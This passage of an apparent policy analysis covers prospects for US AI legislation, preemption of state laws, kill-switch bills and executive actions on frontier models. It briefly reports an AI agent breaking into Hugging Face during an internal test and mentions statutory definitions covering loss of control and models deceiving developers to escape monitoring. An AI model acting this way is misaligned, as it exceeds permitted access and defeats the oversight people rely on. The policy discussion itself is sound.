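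Members of Congress have also sought an antitrust exemption, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do so for safety. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* to protect companies that share information about frontier model risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, but it may not survive the negotiations. An exemption would permit a slowdown without requiring one, so an administration that wants companies to regulate themselves might accept it.

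### How riders fail

Negotiators remove most failed riders in private, before the bill reaches the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The White House resisted, and negotiators removed it, according to a report from The Hill copied on the blog spiegelstuff (2025). Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. There was no recorded vote on removing it, so few people outside Washington knew whom to blame. Since passing a rider in one chamber isn't enough, an AI sponsor in 2027 would need a negotiator who won't agree to the whole bill without it.

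Trump could also veto the bill and accept the damage. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill, and Congress overrode him only because Republicans joined the vote. He has tolerated long funding lapses too, including one of 35 days in 2018–19 and one of 43 days in 2025. Trapnell counts two more in 2026, one of which left the Department of Homeland Security without regular funding from February 14 to April 30.

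Shutdowns have usually gone badly for the party making the demand. In 2025, Senate Democrats held out for health insurance subsidies, a popular cause that affected millions of household budgets, and got only the promise of a vote, which they lost. Missed paychecks would be harder to justify to federal workers if the demand were independent testing of AI models. A funding deadline also doesn't always force a decision, because Congress can pass another stopgap. The military ran on one for all of fiscal 2025, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes.

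Some riders survive because they no longer do much. Axios (2024) reported that the Senate's 2024 defense bill had dozens of provisions on the Pentagon's study and use of AI. A requirement to study a technology doesn't restrict any company that develops it. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a ban. They could similarly weaken a testing rider by changing "shall" to "may", or by letting the Commerce Secretary waive the duty for any company. Trump could weaken it further after signing. When he signed the marijuana rider in 2017, he added a statement that he would apply it consistently with his constitutional responsibilities. Before agreeing to a final text, a sponsor should check who must act, by what date, with what money, and what happens if they don't.

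The president's side can attach riders too. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argues that the election closed the Republican path to preemption for at least two years. That is probably right for a standalone moratorium, since Democrats will control the text. But four Republican senators could still demand a moratorium in exchange for their votes on a defense or funding bill. Democrats could refuse, as Markey and Warren urged in 2025, but as the majority they would now be responsible for passing the bill.

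A less noticeable counter-rider might be more dangerous. Once Congress had created a testing program, Republicans could ask for one sentence in a funding bill that barred the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce it. The program would remain law, but developers would have little reason to comply.

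## Terms both sides might accept

Several AI bills have sponsors from both parties, and in 2025 Trump signed a law on AI-generated sexual images that almost everyone in Congress supported. Sponsors wrote most of the current bills for a Republican Congress, and when they reintroduce the bills in January, Democrats will be able to change the text.

The White House set out its terms in March 2026 in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard, while leaving states some authority, according to Biometric Update. It opposed a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred oversight by existing agencies, which the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed. The framework came out six months before the alarm in September 2026,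 so Trump may since have moved in either direction.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Nearest administration position | What the sides would have to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Safety plans, audits and outside evaluation | Wants preemption, but no new body to write rules | How many state laws give way |
| SAFE AI Act | Maloy (R), Jacobs and Beyer (D) | Federal safety standards for frontier models | Wants a light touch | The standards, or the states' freedom to go further |
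| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran (R), Lieu (D) | Ability to shut a system down on government order | Trump calls a strong president the only guardrail AI needs | Who controls the switch |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No companion chatbots for minors | Favors parental controls and age checks | Privacy, and the fate of state laws |
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Limits on chip sales to China | White House opposed it | Congress's say over export licenses |
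| GRID Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Separate power supplies for data centers | Companies should "pay their own way" | Faster permits for construction |

### A federal standard in return for preemption

Under the most discussed bargain, Democrats would get binding federal safety rules for frontier models, and the president and the industry would get preemption of state laws on the same subject. Neither side can get its part of the deal alone.

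Senators were already discussing such a bargain before the election. On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, support a uniform federal standard (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Cantwell said in March that the standard should sustain innovation while giving people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use" (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, AI & Tech Brief, 2026).

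For Democrats, the value of the trade depends on how much protection state laws already provide. On the bargaining model's 0-to-9 scale, current federal law is at 0. Suppose the laws of California, New York and Illinois give Americans everywhere protection at level 2, because developers follow them nationwide. If a federal law replaced them, a law at 3 would gain Democrats one point instead of three, and a law at 1 would leave the public with less protection than before.

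A commentary in Fortune (2026) also assumes that the states are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than 50 conflicting sets of rules, and concludes that worries about a future patchwork shouldn't delay a federal law. If that is right, the industry has less to gain from preemption than it says, and Democrats have less reason to make concessions for a deal. But three similar laws don't guarantee that a fourth will be similar, and a company planning several years ahead might give up a lot for certainty.

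Democrats also have to consider who would enforce the deal. State attorneys general enforce state laws whatever the president thinks of them, but until January 2029 a federal law would depend on an administration that doesn't want it. A bill that preempts state laws as soon as Trump signs it, before the federal rules are written, could lead to a long period with neither in force. Democrats could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect.

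### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed version of the trade. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill with preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber abilities, had motivated her. The bill they introduced in July had three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida) and three Democratic ones (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia), according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

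The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
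- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a safeguard is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. The definition leaves out most of what voters complain about, including lost jobs and electricity prices, and that narrowness may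 help the bill win Republican support.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed an order would owe up to $10 million a day.

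These limits have some value to the industry. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. LawAI considers it a serious problem that the government can act through old laws, some of them legally questionable for this purpose, without due process for the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could use only the act's emergency orders to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company would gain deadlines, hearings and access to a court.

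Trump would lose some freedom to act, and he may dislike that more than the audits. An administration could still get around the protection by saying it was restricting a model for some other reason, such as ordinary export policy. Companies would probably want tighter wording to prevent this, while the White House would want to keep the option.

The bill also conflicts with the March framework by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to write rules. This would add an office to an existing department, a smaller change than the independent agency Abdul El-Sayed wants. Democrats could make the proposal easier to accept by giving the work to CAISI, the department's testing office.

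Democrats have their own reasons to look at this office carefully. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so an official who disliked the law could try to exempt companies from it. However, the bill requires the thresholds to cover developers whose work poses catastrophic risk. It also lets state attorneys general sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day under the reporting and verification provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would give Democrats some enforcement that Trump doesn't control.

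The bill's timetable is quicker than the SAFE AI Act's. If Trump signed it in July 2027, the main regulations would be due around the end of that year, and large developers' first safety plans and audits in July 2028. His administration would have to carry out the law for about six months after that.

One omission in the FRONTIER Act would be easy to fix. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, the Great American AI Act, protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. It offered those who suffered retaliation reinstatement and double back pay with interest, according to Obernolte's office. Obernolte and Ted Lieu have also sponsored a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and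 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has sponsored the Senate version. Restoring these protections would place little burden on developers unless they broke the law.

### What happens to California's SB 53

"Preemption" can mean anything from removing a few duplicate reporting requirements to ending most state regulation of AI. One law it could affect is California's SB 53, which requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026).

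The June draft's preemption was broader. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and it defined development as what a developer does before deployment. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws but would spare laws on companion chatbots and laws that apply to businesses in general.

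The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would leave states more power, preempting weaker state laws but keeping those that protect people more than the federal law does.

| Part of SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November revision |
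|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and risk assessments | Mostly displaced | Displaced | Stay if stricter than federal law |
| Incident reports | Displaced before release, may survive afterward | Displaced | Stay if stricter than federal law |
| Whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably stay | Stay if stricter than federal law |

The table follows the sponsors' reading of the July text, but courts might read it differently. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the bill forbids "new" obligations without defining the term. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they predate the federal law. A developer would reply that any state duty beyond the federal ones is new. If Congress wants to displace SB 53, it should name that law in the bill or give a cutoff date for "new" obligations.

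The broad June draft and the narrower July bill would both remove SB 53's central duties, but they differ in their effect on other laws. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The June draft would probably have displaced it, because collecting and choosing data come before deployment. The July bill would probably leave it in place, because a general description of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said the "narrower preemption" should inspire confidence, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

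Preemption in the June draft would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the July bill sets no end date. A state legislator might reasonably prefer the June draft for that reason, even though its preemption was broader.

Both sides might accept either of two compromises. Congress could preempt state laws only on the July bill's narrow list of subjects and only for three years, as in the June draft, while keeping the federal duties in force after preemption ended. Companies would then have an incentive to make the federal system work, since Congress would be unlikely to renew preemption if the system had failed. Or Congress could keep the three existing state laws and bar any further ones in the same areas. Developers would know their duties, and Democrats wouldn't have to vote to cancel a law that California already enforces. But other states couldn't pass their own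 laws in those areas, and Republicans who want a single set of rules would have to accept three state laws alongside the federal one.

The November revision gives industry much less. Someone would have to decide whether SB 53 or the federal law was more protective, and the answer might vary by duty. Companies would still have to follow several laws, and some would go to court to find out which. The revision is a good opening position for Democrats, but it offers Trump almost none of what he has asked for.

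### Democrats who reject the trade

In March 2026, five House Democrats introduced a bill to forbid federal preemption of state AI laws. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* lists them as Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs, Ted Lieu and Doris Matsui of California, and April McClain Delaney of Maryland. Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed a Senate version, arguing that Congress had a responsibility to get the technology right but that states must be free to act in the meantime.

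A later Congress could repeal such a law in the same bill that preempted the states. Its main use would be to put its sponsors on record against a deal.

Lieu's position is more flexible than his sponsorship suggests. He said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November, he said he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard. House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and he is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would set only a minimum. A deal over his objection would be much harder to bring to the floor.

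Beyer and Jacobs also lead the SAFE AI Act, with Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Their outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy praised it for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. So Democrats may be able to win some Republican votes by protecting state authority instead of giving it up. But one member from Utah is thin evidence that there are enough such Republicans to make up for losing the president's support.

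Opponents outside Congress often use the same language. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That was a fair description of the draft's effect on future state laws, but less fair as a comparison with current protections, because the draft included federal audits and whistleblower rights that most states lack.

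### Amodei's plan and the light-touch alternative

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stronger law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

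Most of Amodei's plan has a counterpart in the FRONTIER Act, which already includes outside evaluation and lets the government suspend development in an emergency. The waiting period has no counterpart there, and it is the part most vulnerable to the administration's argument about China. If Democrats made the plan their opening offer, they could drop the waiting period and still have a substantial law. They would have to avoid appearing to take instructions from a lab, since David Sacks has already called the plan regulatory capture.

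The Cato Institute wants Congress to pass a modest law, and Londono, its technology analyst, hopes the veto threat will lead Democrats to settle for one. But he has also argued that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), his response to Cantwell's framework, he calls a regulatory patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating.

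Together, those two positions would require large concessions from Democrats. They might prefer a light-touch law to no law if it left the states alone, but they could see one that also displaced SB 53 as worse than no law. They can refuse to pass a weak law even though the veto stops them from enacting a strong one. Londono's argument is strongest for a bill whose federal duties are modest in cost but at least as protective as the state laws it replaces.

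Republicans disagree about what counts as light regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt conflicting state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI developers and end Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Nextgov said the draft mirrored the White House framework, while the Cato Institute contrasted the two and called only Blackburn's proposal heavy-handed. A Democrat seeking Republican votes could borrow from Blackburn's text but couldn't be confident that the White House would approve.

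### Shutdown requirements

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is much shorter than the FRONTIER Act and doesn't depend on preemption. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Homeland Security Department would write the rules within 90 days.

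The House "kill switch" bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to slow or stop a system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill addresses what it calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

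The bill has gaps. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Even for systems offered to others, the bill applies only if the system cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a new model, which has no earnings from the previous year.

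A shutdown order also has technical limits. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but it can't recall stolen copies or copies it has published for anyone to download.

On the right, the main objection is to government power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) described the bill as one that would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". Senator John Kennedy's version avoided this objection by leaving the shutdown switch with the companies. The obvious compromise would require companies to build the switch and let the government order its use only under the FRONTIER Act's limits, with written findings, hearings and orders that expire.

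Trump said in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president. That position conflicts less with this bill than with outside audits, because the bill would give a member of his own cabinet the power to order a shutdown. The bill would still impose a mandatory rule on companies, and Democrats might hesitate to give this administration a power it could use against a company it disliked.

If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders, and no other law could authorize such an order unless it expressly referred to that section of the act. Lieu's bill would need that reference, or the two powers would conflict. The House also has a Stop Rogue AI Act, from New York Republican Mike Lawler and New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, and its sponsors will want a say in any combined text.

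A still smaller law, an AI Incident Reporting Act, could require companies only to report critical safety incidents. It could use the FRONTIER Act's definition, which includes theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The government would learn what is going wrong inside the labs. Companies would mainly object that the reports could leak or help people sue them. Congress could keep the reports confidential if companies accept deadlines and penalties in return. Democrats shouldn't let a law this limited preempt SB 53's other duties.

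### Children, chatbots and the Take It Down precedent

Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it by unanimous consent. The House passed it 409 to 2.

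The law was easier to pass than a testing requirement would be, for several reasons. Teenage victims could describe what had happened to them, whereas the harms that frontier testing is meant to prevent are mostly still forecasts. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, so the president could share the credit. An existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the removal rule. The burden fell on people who post the images and on platforms, several of which supported the bill, while AI developers had no new tests to pass. Congress also didn't have to settle a fight over state laws.

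Even so, a related bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible has moved more slowly. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but support in one chamber doesn't guarantee a vote in the other, and the bill hadn't become law when the law firm Steptoe (2026) published its tracker of federal AI bills in June.

Bills to protect children who use chatbots resemble the Take It Down Act more closely than any frontier bill does. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, after parents told a Senate committee that chatbots had harmed their children. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, make them check users' ages, and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The White House framework also calls for parental controls and age checks, according to Cato.

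The strongest objection is about privacy. A company can't identify minors without checking everyone, so adults might have to show identification to use a chatbot. Companies could also challenge a broad ban as a limit on speech. The sponsors might answer both objections by covering only companion products and allowing age checks that don't require documents.

Preemption needn't be part of this deal. The FRONTIER Act lets states keep laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on self-harm content and parental controls. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump also excluded child safety from the preemption proposal he asked his advisers to draft. If industry allies ask for preemption in a children's bill, Democrats can point to both texts.

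### Chip sales to China

Limits on chip exports may no longer be available for a deal in 2027, because negotiators have agreed to put three chip bills in this year's defense bill. If the chip bills are removed, or Trump vetoes the defense bill, Democrats could work with the Republican sponsors to revive them.

Critics object most to the AI Overwatch Act's review of export licenses. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Say no to veto* (2026) argues that a congressional veto would add gridlock to already complex export controls and could permanently damage American strength. Chipmakers also say lost sales in China would leave them with less money for research.

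The word "veto" overstates what Congress would gain. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure and presenting it to the president. Trump could veto a resolution that blocked a license, and Congress would then have to override him. For him, the review would mainly mean a 30-day delay and a public fight. Democrats could give up the review of individual licenses and keep the fixed limits on the most powerful chips, which don't require a new vote each time.

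### Household power bills

Trump and the Democrats already say nearly the same thing about who should pay for data centers' electricity. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades this requires. The White House made the same point to Congress in its framework. Democrats could therefore send Trump a bill that would write the pledge, which is already his policy, into law.

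A statute would cover companies that didn't sign, and regulators could enforce it. But state commissions set the electricity rates that households pay, while federal regulators oversee wholesale markets and long-distance transmission. To influence household rates, Congress has often told state commissions to consider a standard without making them adopt it. Such a bill would be easy for Trump to sign but might not lower anyone's electricity costs. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

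Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act goes much further. It would require new data centers to use off-grid power and give existing ones ten years to switch. Households would no longer share the cost of supplying data centers with power, but a data center with its own gas plant could still push up fuel prices and pollute the air nearby. The requirement would also slow construction wherever generators are scarce, giving Trump reason to repeat his "Golden Goose" complaint.

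A compromise would let data centers stay on the grid if they paid for new power plants and lines, including any capacity they reserved and didn't use. Otherwise, a company could ask a utility to build for a large data center and then cancel, leaving other customers to pay. In return, Democrats could offer faster federal permits to projects that meet this condition. Trump has wanted quicker permits since the 2025 AI Action Plan, and the companies need them. Environmental groups and the Democrats who favor a moratorium would object to speeding up construction, so the party's leaders would need to decide how many of those Democrats' votes they could lose and still pass the bill.

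## What the executive branch can do on its own

Trump already makes AI policy without Congress. Over the past year he has used executive orders, a lawsuit and export controls to pressure states with AI laws and to influence when companies release frontier models. He can keep doing so in 2027 whatever Democrats pass. If Congress passed an AI law over his objections, his appointees would be responsible for carrying it out and would have many chances to weaken it.

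An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers and money Congress has given them, but it can't create new fines, provide new money or cancel a state law. The next president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026) points out that the order doesn't invalidate any state law itself. It gives agencies several ways to put pressure on the states, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out:

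- The Justice Department would create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026.
- States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Agencies would also consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

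The lawsuits have produced the clearest result so far. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over a law on algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. The law requires the algorithms' developers and users to make disclosures and prevent discrimination. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the law forces AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias. This appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

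Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced a bill on May 2 to remove the required bias audits and postpone the law to January 2027. The administration thus won a reprieve for one company without a court judgment. It was at most partly responsible for the bill, which was the state's third attempt to rewrite the law.

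The case is only a limited threat to frontier laws such as California's SB 53. The Justice Department objects to Colorado's treatment of discrimination, which SB 53 doesn't address. Its complaint also leaves out the Colorado law's effects on other states, as Jenner & Block note, although Trump's order named interstate commerce as a ground for lawsuits. Winning on that ground became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the pork came from other states. A free speech challenge may be more promising for the administration, since SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans and the order singles out state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information.

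The administration has moved more slowly on its threat to withhold funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, for which Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021. About $22 billion of that will remain after states have paid for new networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* (2026). The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this remainder, as far as federal law allows.

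An agency can't freely add conditions to money Congress has already assigned. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter that the 2021 law clearly specifies how each state may use its share. A state that lost money over its AI law would probably sue on similar grounds.

Commerce missed the March 11 deadline for its list of state laws and still hadn't published one in late April, when Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported on the Colorado suit. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90-day deadline starts only when the list comes out. Still, a vague threat may lead a state legislature to drop a bill because it doesn't know how much money the bill would cost the state.

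### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 led Trump to sign a second order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It deals mostly with cybersecurity. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the systems' cyber abilities.

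The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. These partners would use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems, so the public might wait longer than 30 days for it.

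The order says that nothing in this section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The legal website Just Security explains that Trump couldn't have required either without a law to support him, and the order doesn't cite one. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the same section creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Democrats could build on that test in a statute, though it covers only hacking, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

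The 60 days ended on August 1 without a publicly confirmed framework, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

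### How Anthropic lost two models for almost three weeks

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal basis, which the government hasn't published. Export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and treat giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license, effective immediately and without public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to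 control access to an AI model.

A weak point in the legal argument is that export controls traditionally haven't covered remote use, where someone receives a model's answers over the internet while the model stays on the company's servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the rules "a strained fit" and adds that in May 2025 the Commerce Department itself rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

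The two sides also disputed the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so some observers suspected a vendetta.

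The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed to look for weaknesses in its own security, involve officials in later releases and disclose any malicious use. The department's AI testing office also tested the model's new safety filter. Democrats want to write similar duties into law for all the largest developers. The administration obtained Anthropic's commitments in less than three weeks, but they bind only that company, and a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

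OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it previewed the model to a small group of partners instead. It said that the government had requested this and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on July 8, 12 days after the preview, that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's cooperation was technically voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

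### Hands-off or a licensing system

*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), a November NPR report, describes the administration's AI policy as "hands-off". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October Lawfare article, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice though no law created it.

The written federal rules on AI are hands-off. A startup can release a new chatbot without federal permission or a federal safety test, and even the largest labs have no published federal standard to meet. Trump has also spent much of his effort on AI removing rules, including state rules.

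"Licensing" better describes what happened to the most powerful models in June, when the government saw them early, limited who could use them, and decided when they could reach the public. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion on June 26.

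Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the administration's system has no criteria, decision deadlines or appeal process that outsiders can see. Conner notes that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly favor a company in which the president's family had invested.

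The public record so far is mainly one order and one request, so it is too early to say that every frontier model needs approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* comes closest to reconciling the two descriptions by calling the approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Democrats who want public rules would be asking Trump to give up some of his freedom to decide case by case.

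### The White House's plans for a Democratic Congress

The White House began preparing for a Democratic victory in April 2026. *Trump White House maps path to govern without Congress if Democrats win* (Bose and Reid, 2026), a Reuters report from two days before the election, cites a White House official and two other people who knew of the plans. Deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller and budget director Russell Vought had been working with White House lawyers on actions Trump could take alone. The lawyers were also studying how far he could stretch his powers and how the administration would respond to the resulting lawsuits.

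The planned actions concern immigration, tariffs, housing costs and federal spending, but two of the methods could easily extend to AI. Vought was examining which priorities the administration could pursue with money Congress had already provided. He also wanted to give political appointees more influence over which programs receive federal grants, which would make it easier to carry out the December order's plan to deny grants to states with AI laws.

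A source told Reuters that Trump would be "very comfortable" governing by executive authority. If so, Democrats can't count on him becoming impatient enough to negotiate. He may want their votes to pass funding and new laws, but he can continue his current AI policy without them. The courts could still stop him where he exceeds his powers.

### How an administration can weaken a law it opposes

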